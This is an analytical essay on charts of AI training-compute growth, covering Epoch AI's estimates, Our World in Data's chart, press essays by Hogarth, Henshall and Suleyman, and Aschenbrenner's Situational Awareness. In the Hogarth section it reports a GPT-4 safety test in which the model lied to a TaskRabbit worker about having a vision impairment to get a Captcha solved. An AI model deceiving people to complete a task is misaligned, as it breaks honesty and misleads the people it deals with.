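In 2024 Epoch AI recommended summarising the overall growth in training compute as 4–5× a year. It also found strong evidence that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018. When it refitted the trend to a thousand random resamplings of the data, a line with a bend beat a straight line every time. One possible reason for the slowdown is that researchers had at first run small experiments on hardware that could handle much bigger ones. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to assemble. Epoch AI wasn't confident in this explanation.

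The size of the slowdown depends heavily on two data points, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI preferred to leave them out because, unlike most modern models, they used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. That choice is reasonable, but it greatly affects the result. Over five years, growth of 3.3× a year multiplies compute by about 390, while growth of 4.2× a year multiplies it by about 1,300. AlphaGo Zero is also at the top of OpenAI's 2018 chart, so anyone who presents today's trend as a continuation of that one is extending a line that ends at AlphaGo Zero with one that excludes it.

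For a while, training compute grew faster for language models than for other AI systems because language models started small. After they caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020, their growth slowed to about 5× a year. The 5× on the current dashboard covers a different set of models from the earlier estimates, and its interval overlaps with theirs, so it is not a sign that growth has picked up since 2024.

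Epoch AI tested its summary by starting from GPT-3 in May 2020 and applying the growth rate. At 4× a year, the largest model in March 2023 would have used 10^25 FLOP, and at 5× a year it would have used 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25, falls between the two. But the rates came from data that included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have chosen a rate between 3.2× and 6.9× a year and predicted between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still a much better forecast than Brockman's, though the range spans about an order of magnitude.

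### The right-hand end of the chart

Compute estimates are least reliable for the most recent models, which matter most to people worried about the near future. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. A developer had directly reported the total for only one, Inflection-2. Epoch AI calculated the total for seven from parameter counts and dataset sizes, and estimated it for another seven from benchmark scores alone. It gave no figure for eight others, all from OpenAI or Google and including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but judged that they were probably above the threshold. Epoch AI also found 22 more models that might belong on the list.

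Developers have disclosed less since then. According to Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the yearly AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. It adds that outsiders can still estimate training compute independently. But counting operations requires parameter counts and dataset sizes, and estimating from hardware requires training duration. Without these figures, outsiders must rely mostly on leaks, spending figures and test scores. Stanford HAI also reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with compute among the main gaps.

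Our World in Data's chart leaves out models with no compute estimate, so readers can't tell how many important models are missing from its upper right corner. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but this will be hard to check if companies don't publish their models' training compute.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, was for a long time the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest in a 2026 summary. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an October 2026 New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice the compute of Grok 4. If the record had grown 5× a year from Grok 4, it would have been close to 4 × 10^27 by October 2026.

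The right end of the chart looks flatter than the headline rate. This could mean that single training runs are growing more slowly, or that developers have completed larger ones without disclosing them. Sevilla and colleagues had already listed undisclosed models as a possible reason for the apparent slowdown in their own data. The chart doesn't show which explanation is right, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) acknowledged in a footnote that data on closed frontier models were limited beyond early 2025. The dashboard's 5× is therefore much better evidence about growth up to early 2025 than about growth in 2026.

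A third possibility is that companies now use their compute differently. The dots count only the final training run, not the experiments before it, so a company's dots can fall while its total compute use rises. Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other research took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. It also found that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

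### Whether growth will continue

Epoch AI says on its dashboard that growth in compute, cost and power appears set to continue through 2030. In a 2025 essay, however, it argued that scaling was likely to slow soon because each new step takes longer to prepare.

The argument is that investors don't know how much money a vastly larger model would make, so they will probably pay for a tenfold increase in compute, see what it earns and only then pay for the next. Larger increases also take longer to build. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and a data centre costing a few billion takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the world would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase adds about a year. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion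 worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the delays push the date to about 2035.

The essay allowed for exceptions, such as xAI building its Colossus data centre in 122 days. It added that training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if companies devoted a larger share of their computing power to them.

By late 2026 the leading companies' spending had not slowed. OpenAI's was tripling each year, well above the essay's 2.2×, and Anthropic's was growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This is evidence against the essay's "soon", but not against its underlying argument, because the longest delays come at scales that no company has reached yet.

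Spending is also an imperfect guide to the size of training runs. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. Although AI chips have been getting about 49% more powerful per dollar each year, demand from OpenAI and Anthropic helped push up rental prices by about 30% in early 2026, so some of the extra spending went to higher prices, not more compute.

The supply of chips is the clearest limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Companies whose computing power grows faster than the world's must take a growing share of the total. In Epoch AI's example, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only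 as fast as the total. Sustaining growth of 4× a year would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure annually, starting from about a trillion dollars. Epoch AI called the trend "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", by which it meant that AI would have to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Growth is even harder to sustain for single training runs. If the compute used in a single run grows 5× a year while new chip capacity grows 2.5×, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. If that share started at 1%, a single run would need all the world's new chips in less than seven years. Developers can get more compute from the same chips by training for longer, which has provided about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

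The money and the data centres under construction make another year or two of rapid growth plausible, but they don't justify extending the chart's 5× line far into the 2030s.

### How Our World in Data connects compute to capability

The best-known version of the chart appeared in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), an article by the site's founder, Max Roser. The chart's title includes the claim "As training computation has increased, AI systems have become more powerful", and Roser wrote that the visualisation shows this. Strictly speaking, it doesn't, because it plots compute against time and has no measure of capability, though short captions describe what some of the systems could do. Readers who compare Theseus, a mechanical mouse that found its way through a maze in 1950, with Google's PaLM, which could explain jokes in 2022, can see that AI improved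 as compute grew, but almost everything else in computing also improved over those seven decades.

The rest of the article makes a better case. An earlier chart compares AI systems with people on tests of handwriting, speech, image and language recognition, and the scores rise until they pass the human level. This is evidence that capability increased, though this chart also plots the change by date, not by compute. Roser described compute as one of three fundamental factors, along with algorithms and data, and mentioned in an endnote that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been falling exponentially. According to the same endnote, PaLM used over five million times as much training compute as AlexNet. If reaching the same performance takes less compute every year, that number understates how much capability has grown through compute and algorithms combined, and gives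 little indication of how much of the growth came from compute.

Roser also used the trend to look ahead, citing the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She had asked when developers could afford as much training compute as it might take to match a human brain, and she put a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2040. Forecasting capability from compute in this way requires an estimate of the brain's computing power, which Roser noted is highly uncertain. He wrote that there were no signs of the trends hitting limits anytime soon, but an endnote added that Epoch AI researchers thought growth would most likely fall back to the pace of Moore's law in the early 2030s.

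The subtitle of *Scaling up*, the site's 2025 article, attributes recent AI systems more to building larger systems than to scientific breakthroughs. The article supports this with research on scaling and the example of three-digit addition, which small language models failed at and larger ones handled easily. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

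The pages for the interactive chart are much more restrained. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* defines a FLOP and lists some reasons why one model needs more computation than another, but doesn't claim that more computation makes AI better. The current version lets readers colour the dots by whether the developer reported the figure or Epoch AI estimated it, and gives the error bands in the accompanying text. Neither page mentions danger. Roser's article says that people could use AI for "some extraordinarily bad" goals, and *Scaling up* raises the concern that harmful behaviours could appear abruptly, but someone who copies only the chart leaves out both arguments.

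## Three press essays built on the same curve, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, three writers used the curve to make different arguments to general readers. The investor Ian Hogarth used it in the Financial Times to call for a slower race to build AI. The journalist Will Henshall used it in TIME to explain why AI would keep improving. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, used it to predict abundance. All three wrote that compute had grown, that it would keep growing and that more of it makes models more capable. They supported these claims to very different degrees, and only Hogarth argued at any length that more capable models are more dangerous.

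### Hogarth's call to slow down

Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups when he published his essay in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. His table compares the largest AI models of 2012 with those of 2022. Compute rises a hundred-million-fold, from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP. Training data rises from 150 gigabytes of labelled images to 45,000 gigabytes. Hogarth labelled the larger figure the entire internet, but that much data would fit on a few large hard drives. The capabilities row goes from recognising images like a beginner to passing the bar exam, beating people at many games and deceiving humans.

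The table supports the capability step better than a compute chart can, because it includes what models could do. But its rows don't all describe the same systems. The 2022 column lists poker among the games, and Sevilla and colleagues dropped some poker programs from their trend lines because those programs used unusually little compute. The bar exam pass seems to belong to GPT-4, a 2023 model that was trained with about 20 times the compute given in the column. By Hogarth's own account, its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. Compute, data and ability all increase between the table's only two columns, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

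Below the table, Hogarth printed the graph from the Sevilla study and told readers they could see "an explosion in the past two years". Sevilla and colleagues had stopped counting in February 2022, 14 months before his essay, and had found that compute for the large-scale models was growing more slowly than for the rest, which is closer to the opposite. Hogarth's next paragraph says growth since 2016 has continued at a similar rate to before, which is faithful to the study but inconsistent with an explosion.

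He expected growth to continue because the labs were waiting for new chips and had more money from investors to spend. He wrote that models trained in 2024 would use as much as 100 times the compute of the largest existing models. If he was counting from GPT-4, that means about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which no known model had reached by the autumn of 2026. If he was counting from the 10^24 in his table, it means 10^26, and Epoch AI dates the first model above that level, Grok 3, to February 2025.

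Hogarth also used the forecast to argue that, since the next models needed hardware that the labs didn't yet have, governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to it.

### How Hogarth got from compute to danger

Hogarth argued that developers grow large models more than they program them, and that ten times more compute or data can suddenly give a model very different abilities. His example was again the bar exam, where GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. If abilities appear suddenly, a developer who scales up a model can't know beforehand what it will be able to do, so the growth of compute is itself a source of danger. Neither OpenAI's 2018 post nor Brockman's testimony had connected compute growth to danger. Clark had in 2019, but he argued instead that existing weaknesses would grow along with the systems.

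The bar exam is weak evidence for sudden jumps. A percentile is a rank, and many candidates have similar scores, so a moderate rise in the number of correct answers can move a model ahead of most of them. Hogarth also didn't give the compute for either model, so readers can't tell how large an increase produced the change.

Unforeseen abilities would matter less if developers could make sure that a new model did what people wanted. Researchers call this problem alignment. To support his claim that the labs were neglecting it, Hogarth cited his research for the 2021 *State of AI* report, which had found fewer than 100 alignment researchers at the core AGI labs. They made up 2% of the staff at DeepMind and about 7% at OpenAI, though Anthropic had 42% of its team on the problem. These numbers are decent evidence of the labs' priorities in 2021, but not of how hard alignment is or how many people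 it would take.

Hogarth's comparison with the first nuclear test supports his argument more strongly. Before the Trinity test of 1945, physicists showed by calculation that the bomb would almost certainly not ignite the atmosphere. Hogarth pointed out that nobody understood large language models well enough to do a similar calculation for them. This argument rests on ignorance, so it applies to a model of any size whose abilities are unknown. More compute makes it more pressing only if bigger models can do more harm.

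Hogarth illustrated the harm with a scenario borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic and specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. The scenario clearly shows how a machine could follow instructions and still kill people, but it assumes a superintelligent machine, and the compute curve doesn't show when one would arrive. Hogarth acknowledged that estimates for AGI ran from a decade to half a century or more, although an AI researcher had told him over dinner that it was possible "from now onwards".

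Hogarth's most concrete evidence was a safety test of GPT-4. Testers prompted the model to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The test showed that a model could deceive someone to complete a task, but Hogarth didn't compare GPT-4 with a smaller model, so he couldn't show that deception comes with scale.

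Hogarth also described harms that would not require superintelligence. An AI that is very good at writing software could help make cyberweapons, and chatbots and deepfakes were already hurting people. He reported the opposing view of the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, that existentially dangerous AI was "hype" that companies used to attract attention and capital. He proposed moving work on what he called God-like AI to a highly secure facility run by an intergovernmental body, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, and outlawing it everywhere else.

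The essay makes a real attempt at the risk step, pointing to unpredictable jumps and neglected safety research. Most of this argument does not depend on the chart. Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, called the essay "insightful — but also terrifying" and reprinted the passage about Russell's oceans.

### Henshall's explanation of continued progress

Henshall's *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (2023) states its forecast in its title, and nearly the whole article supports that forecast. Henshall asked whether each of the three usual inputs (compute, data and algorithms) could keep improving.

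Henshall's compute figures went back much further than Hogarth's. The Perceptron Mark I of 1957, which learned to tell whether a card was marked on its left or right side, took about 700,000 operations to train. GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion, or 2.1 × 10^25. To explain the change of pace around 2010, Henshall cited Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. Until then, the price of computing had fallen steadily, but researchers had concentrated on new techniques. Then they realised that making models bigger kept improving results, and developers began to spend much more on training.

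Henshall explained why more compute makes AI systems more capable, a link Hogarth had mostly illustrated with examples. More compute lets a system process more data, and so learn from more examples. It also lets the system represent the relationships in those data in finer detail. A language model trained on more text has processed more sentences in which "run" follows "home", so it can better predict when "run" is likely to come next. This account is intuitive, but it doesn't show how much each extra unit of compute helps.

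Henshall compared the Perceptron's six training examples with about a billion for Meta's language model LLaMA, a rise of more than 160-million-fold. That multiple is probably about a thousand times too small, because Meta said when it announced LLaMA that it had trained the model on over a trillion tokens. Correcting the figure would strengthen the article's point.

Henshall also considered what might slow the growth in compute. Sevilla expected companies to keep raising their spending until extra compute improved performance only slightly, after which growth would fall back to the pace at which computing gets cheaper. A shortage of data was a more immediate worry, as Epoch AI had predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI thought there was "still lots to go", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that a shortage would interrupt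 scaling at about 10%. Both men led companies that needed investors to believe in scaling, but Sevilla, who led no such company, was also confident that developers would find a way around the problem.

Henshall cited Epoch AI research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. This gain, a factor of about 2.5 a year, comes on top of the growth in compute and does not appear on a compute chart.

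Henshall's forecast for "at least the next few years" has held up well. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used 24 times as much compute, a growth rate of about 3.9× a year. AI also kept getting more capable, as he expected.

Henshall's essay says little about danger. Near the top he quotes a US senator whose constituents kept calling AI "scary", and in the last paragraph he reports a warning from Amodei's Senate testimony that AI could soon help many more people cause havoc, especially through biology. He doesn't examine this route from capability to harm. Readers who already found AI scary would get a good reason to expect further progress, but only one paragraph on whether their fear was justified. It would be unfair to fault Henshall for this, because he set out to explain why progress would continue, and he argued for that more carefully than either of the other two essays did.

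### Suleyman's trillion

Suleyman published his essay on his own website on 8 April 2026. He wrote that training compute for frontier models had grown a trillion-fold since he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, from 10^14 FLOP to over 10^26, and that everything else in AI followed from this. He wrote that progress would continue if the trend did, and predicted that it would.

Most of the essay explains why. Nvidia's leading chip went from 312 teraFLOP/s in 2020 to 2,250 in 2024. Memory became about four times as fast at supplying data, and better networks let hundreds of thousands of chips work on a single job. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train BERT, a small language model from 2018, from 167 minutes on eight chips in 2020 to 3.4 minutes on eight of their successors about five years later.

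These gains in speed raise the dots only when developers use them for bigger training runs. Developers have done so, but faster chips account for the smaller part of the growth. A 7.2-fold gain over four years is 1.6× a year, while training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The remaining factor of three a year has to come from using more chips and running them for longer, which costs money. Suleyman mentioned "unprecedented levels of investment" but said little about how long investors would keep paying.

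Suleyman also described a shift to shorter numbers, which complicates the trillion figure. Developers used to train models with numbers 32 bits long and now often use 8 or even 4 bits, which makes each calculation quicker. Our World in Data notes that the data behind its chart are not adjusted for this, so calculations count equally whether their numbers are short or long. Some of the growth in operations therefore comes from making each operation smaller. If models lose little accuracy, as Suleyman wrote, the smaller operations are about as useful as the larger ones, though not quite the same unit.

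Suleyman listed a shortage of data among the sceptics' objections but never returned to it. He took energy seriously, and called the path to sustainable expansion "not yet realized". He mentioned Microsoft's Maia 200 chip throughout the essay, although he described it as an inference chip, meaning one for running finished models. These mentions promote Microsoft's hardware as much as they explain the growth of training compute.

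Suleyman gave much less attention to the step from more compute to greater capability. He wrote that the story has "a crystal-clear ending - better AI" and saw no reason to think that the scaling laws were nearly finished, but he gave no test scores from models of different sizes. His closest evidence is a figure for how quickly the cost of answering hard science questions had fallen, which is about price. Grok 4 would have been an awkward example for him because it stood out so little from smaller rivals, though Transformer reports a suspicion that it lacked the other labs' improvements in algorithms. More compute might still produce better AI in general, but this is less certain than he made it sound.

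Suleyman also forecast another thousand-fold increase in "effective compute" by the end of 2028. He had earlier defined this as the number of calculations a computer can actually perform during training. On that definition the forecast looks much too high, since growth of 5× a year gives only about an 80-fold rise between April 2026 and the end of 2028. The usual definition also counts gains from better algorithms. Suleyman said the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, which gives a further factor of about 17 over the same period. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1,400, so the forecast is reasonable if he meant the usual definition. Two weeks later Suleyman (2026) posted on X that the world was heading for "1000x the existing 1,000,000,000,000x". That multiplies a rise in effective compute by a rise in training compute alone. If he had counted algorithmic gains in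 both, the existing multiple would have been far more than a trillion.

MIT Technology Review ran a shorter version on the same day as the website. That version, *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026), says that "training data" has grown a trillion-fold. This must be a slip, because the same sentence measures the growth in flops, and both the website and the post on X have "training compute". According to Our World in Data, training data have doubled every nine to ten months since 2010, which comes to roughly 260,000-fold to a million-fold growth over 15 years. A reader who took the magazine's sentence literally would overestimate the growth of data by a factor of at least a million.

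Suleyman expected this to lead to "cognitive abundance", with teams of AI workers that write code for months, negotiate contracts and manage logistics. He wrote that scaling had immense implications for what it means to be human, but named no way it could go wrong.

### The multiples from a common start

The growth factors of a hundred million, a trillion and 30 quintillion, the last implied by Henshall's two figures, can't all describe the same growth. The table shows each one recalculated with AlexNet, at 5 × 10^17 FLOP, as the first point. Growth rates are based on whole calendar years.

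| | First point (FLOP) | Last point (FLOP) | Multiple | Growth per year | Multiple from AlexNet | Growth per year from AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth | 10^16 (2012) | 10^24 (2022) | 100 million | 6.3× | 2 million | 4.3× |
| Henshall | 7 × 10^5 (1957) | 2.1 × 10^25 (2023) | 30 quintillion | 2.0× | 42 million | 4.9× |
| Suleyman | 10^14 (2010) | 10^26 (2025) | 1 trillion | 6.3× | 200 million | 4.4× |

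The largest of the original multiples is 300 billion times the smallest, mainly because the three essays start counting from different points. With a common start, the ratio falls to 100, and the remaining difference comes from the last points, which are up to three years apart. The resulting growth rates are between 4.3× and 4.9× a year, well within the range of Epoch AI's estimates, so none of the essays is badly wrong about the trend.

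Readers can learn little from a multiple alone. Henshall's figures imply by far the largest increase but also by far the slowest growth, because they cover 66 years, most of them before developers began spending heavily on training.

Hogarth's and Suleyman's starting points are also unusually low because they are close to the compute of a typical notable model, not the largest. AlexNet used about 50 times the compute that Hogarth gave for the largest model of 2012, even though his table names ImageNet, the image collection on which AlexNet trained. It used 5,000 times Suleyman's figure for 2010, so 3.7 of his 12 orders of magnitude of growth had already occurred by 2012. Both starting points are close to the Sevilla study's trend lines for notable models, which pass through roughly 2 × 10^14 to 7 × 10^14 FLOP in 2010 and, depending on the models included, 10^16 to 10^17 in 2012. The end points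 are the largest models of their day, and comparing a typical early model with a record-breaking recent one inflates the multiple.

A fairer comparison uses the same kind of model at both ends. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to record-setting models starts at about 6 × 10^16 FLOP in 2009, and reaching 10^26 from there is a 1.7-billion-fold increase. They cautioned that a few outliers can dominate such a line, so this figure is rough. For notable models in general, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth at 4.1× a year since 2010, which is a 1.6-billion-fold increase over 15 years. Both increases are hundreds of times smaller than a trillionfold.

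Different comparisons can also produce the same headline number. In a passage reprinted by Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months*, Our World in Data gives the increase from AlexNet to Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as 100 million times. This matches Hogarth's multiple, but it starts with 50 times more compute and ends with 50 times more, a year later. Lennart Heim, one of the researchers behind the Sevilla study, gave the increase as 55 million times over 12 years in a summary of the study. His figure is consistent with a rise along the study's trend line from one typical model to another.

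No conclusion in the three articles depends on the exact multiple, and two million is already more than most people can picture. But a bigger number doesn't make the case stronger, and Garfinkel's objection to OpenAI's chart applies here too. If going from beginner-level image recognition to the abilities in Hogarth's table took a hundred million times more compute rather than two million, then scaling is a less effective way to make AI more capable, and the next tenfold increase should worry his readers less.

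### What separates the warning from the promise

Hogarth and Suleyman differ most over whether anyone can foresee what more compute will bring. Hogarth's warning relies on abilities that jump without notice, while Suleyman wrote that the capabilities produced by the trend seem "quite easy to predict". If Suleyman is right, Hogarth's warning is much less urgent, because developers and governments could see a dangerous ability coming and prepare for it. But if abilities do jump without notice, Suleyman has less reason to be sure that a thousand times more effective compute will deliver the AI workers he described.

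They might both be partly right. Average performance over many tasks could rise smoothly while particular abilities appeared abruptly. That would support Hogarth's argument more than Suleyman's, because the danger comes from particular abilities, such as knowing how to make a weapon. A good forecast of the average wouldn't show when those would appear.

Suleyman left danger out of his essay even though he thinks AI poses risks. The Economist's *Mustafa Suleyman on the coming age of AI*, the page for a podcast interview with him, mentions "grave risks" alongside the benefits. *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species* (Hunt, 2026) reports that in September 2026, five months after the essay, he told the BBC that unmanaged AI systems could evolve into a "silicon species" that competes with humans, and asked for tighter guardrails. He could have written a warning in April with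 the same view of compute, but he wrote about abundance, in an essay that also advertised his employer's chip.

Hogarth also had a financial interest, as a small shareholder in Anthropic, but in his essay he asked governments to turn companies like it into something like CERN. His argument for this, that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent machine, would be just as strong without the compute figures, but he would have had much less basis for telling governments to act before the end of 2023.

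## The "counting the OOMs" graphics in Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays about the coming decade of AI. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he put a scale of ability next to a compute curve and extended both to the end of 2027. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by then models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and wrote that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

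### What the main graphic shows

The main graphic plots effective compute against years on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new training method let a lab match last year's model with a tenth of the compute, Aschenbrenner counted that as one order of magnitude (OOM), the same as using ten times more compute with the old method. Because the two factors multiply, their OOMs add, so he could reduce the forecast to a short sum, a method he called "counting the OOMs".

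Aschenbrenner measured the models' ability by school age. He likened GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler because it could put together a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. He likened GPT-3, from 2020, to an elementary schooler because it could do very basic arithmetic and write simple marketing copy, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-schooler because it could write and debug code and beat most high-school students on their own exams. He called comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" but thought this one informative.

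Other graphics in the chapter support the same story. One plots GPT-4's rank among human test-takers. Another shows scores on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, passing the top of the range that professional forecasters had predicted. A third vividly shows the output of OpenAI's video model Sora improving with more compute, but it is little evidence of whether more compute can turn a chatbot into a researcher.

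### Rebuilding the sum

For physical compute, Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. He estimated that compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Epoch AI has since cut its estimate for GPT-2 by about half, which raises the factor to about 11,000, just above the top of his range.

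Algorithmic progress was harder to estimate because the labs had stopped publishing their improvements. Aschenbrenner started from a long-run trend of 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives 2 OOMs over four years. But GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2, and OpenAI had finished the main part of GPT-4's training in 2022, so perhaps only two years of progress had gone into GPT-4. He therefore estimated a gain of 1 to 2 OOMs.

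Aschenbrenner thought 2 more OOMs of compute were very likely by the end of 2027, which would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought 3 OOMs were plausible, with a cluster costing over $100 billion. He expected better algorithms to add another 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
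| Better algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs |
| The same as a multiple | 30,000 to 1 million | 1,000 to 1 million |

His best guess for the second total was 5 OOMs, a 100,000-fold increase. But the trends he stated, 0.5 OOMs a year for compute and 0.5 for algorithms, add up to only 4 OOMs, or 10,000-fold, over the four years he was counting. To illustrate his best guess, he wrote that if GPT-4 had taken three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train an equally good model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so a minute is about right for 5 OOMs, but with 4 OOMs the training would take about 13 minutes.

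Part of the gap comes from the length of the period. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the end of 2027 is nearly five years later, and 1 OOM a year would give 4.8. But Aschenbrenner multiplied the algorithmic trend by four rather than five, which gives 2 OOMs. A total of 5 then requires 3 from compute, the amount he called plausible rather than the amount he called very likely. This is still a defensible guess, because Epoch AI estimated at the time that overall training compute was growing 4–5× a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs, which adds up to about 3 over nearly five years.

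The choice matters because the argument depends on a jump as big as the last one. Four OOMs is below even the low end of the range for GPT-2 to GPT-4, so on the stated trends the next jump would be smaller than the last by a factor of between 3 and 100.

The jumps also differ in how much comes from physical compute, which accounts for roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 but only half of them on the stated trends after that. The comparison therefore relies on an OOM of better algorithms being worth as much as an OOM of extra compute. This is true by definition for the test researchers used to measure the algorithmic gain, such as recognising images or predicting text, but it is an assumption for other abilities, including the ability to do research.

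### The part left off the chart

According to its caption, the graphic shows only base models, which have had just their initial training on large amounts of text. It leaves out what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, his word for changes that make an existing base model more useful. He compared a model without these changes to someone who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Letting the model work step by step, which takes very little extra training, could improve its performance on such problems more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would.

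He gave several other examples. Raters liked a small model trained on human ratings of its answers as much as a model over a hundred times larger without that training. On a benchmark of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, a system that combines a model with software for planning and using tools, solved 14% to 23%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that better training and tools raised the same GPT-4 base model's score on METR's tasks from 5% to nearly 40%.

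Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 a chatbot could usefully produce a few hundred tokens of reasoning. He equated that with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens with months. He cited a result by Jones (2021) on the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If language models behaved the same way, which he explicitly left open, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

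Aschenbrenner thought unhobbling gains were hard to convert into OOMs but were at least roughly as large as those from compute and from algorithms. If so, the graph leaves out perhaps a third or more of the progress it is supposed to explain. The school-age labels also don't quite fit the dots, because Aschenbrenner blamed hobbling for most of GPT-4's failures at things a high-schooler can do and wrote that the raw intelligence was mostly there. The high-school label therefore describes what GPT-4 might do after improvements that aren't on the chart. Such a label is hard to disprove, because anyone who finds a gap in a model's abilities can blame it on hobbling.

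### From another equal jump to AGI

Situational Awareness argues that about 5 OOMs of effective compute took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, and that roughly 5 more would arrive by the end of 2027. It infers that a second jump of the same size should take models to the level of something like a PhD or an expert. Unhobbling would turn that expert from a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a company, use a computer and work on a project alone for weeks.

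The main obstacle Aschenbrenner described was a shortage of training data. He saw "a very real chance" that it would stall progress. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web held about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Researchers had found that repeating data helps less and less, and hardly at all after about 16 repetitions.

His reasons for optimism were mostly analogies. A person learning from a maths textbook reads a few pages, thinks, tries problems and gets some wrong, whereas a language model in training skims the book once. Models might learn far more from the same text if they could study it more like a person. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. People at the labs also seemed confident, but the labs kept their results secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether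 that confidence was justified.

The chapter contains both "the error bars are large" and "We are on course for AGI by 2027". Both can be true if 2027 is just the most likely date, but readers will remember the second more easily, partly because the graphic shows a smooth line.

An addendum gives a subtler argument that doesn't depend on the 2027 date, the school-age comparisons or the assumption that AGI is 5 OOMs above GPT-4. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so Aschenbrenner suggested spreading the uncertainty over OOMs rather than years. He expected the 2020s to cover more than 10 OOMs. After that, he expected growth to slow because spending would run into the limits of the economy, chip designers would have used up the one-off gains from specialising chips for AI, and algorithmic progress would slow as the supply of new researchers ran out. If the world passes through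 many OOMs this decade and few in the next, then AGI is either fairly close or a long way off. This is a good reason to give the 2020s more weight than an average decade.

### Are the steps equal?

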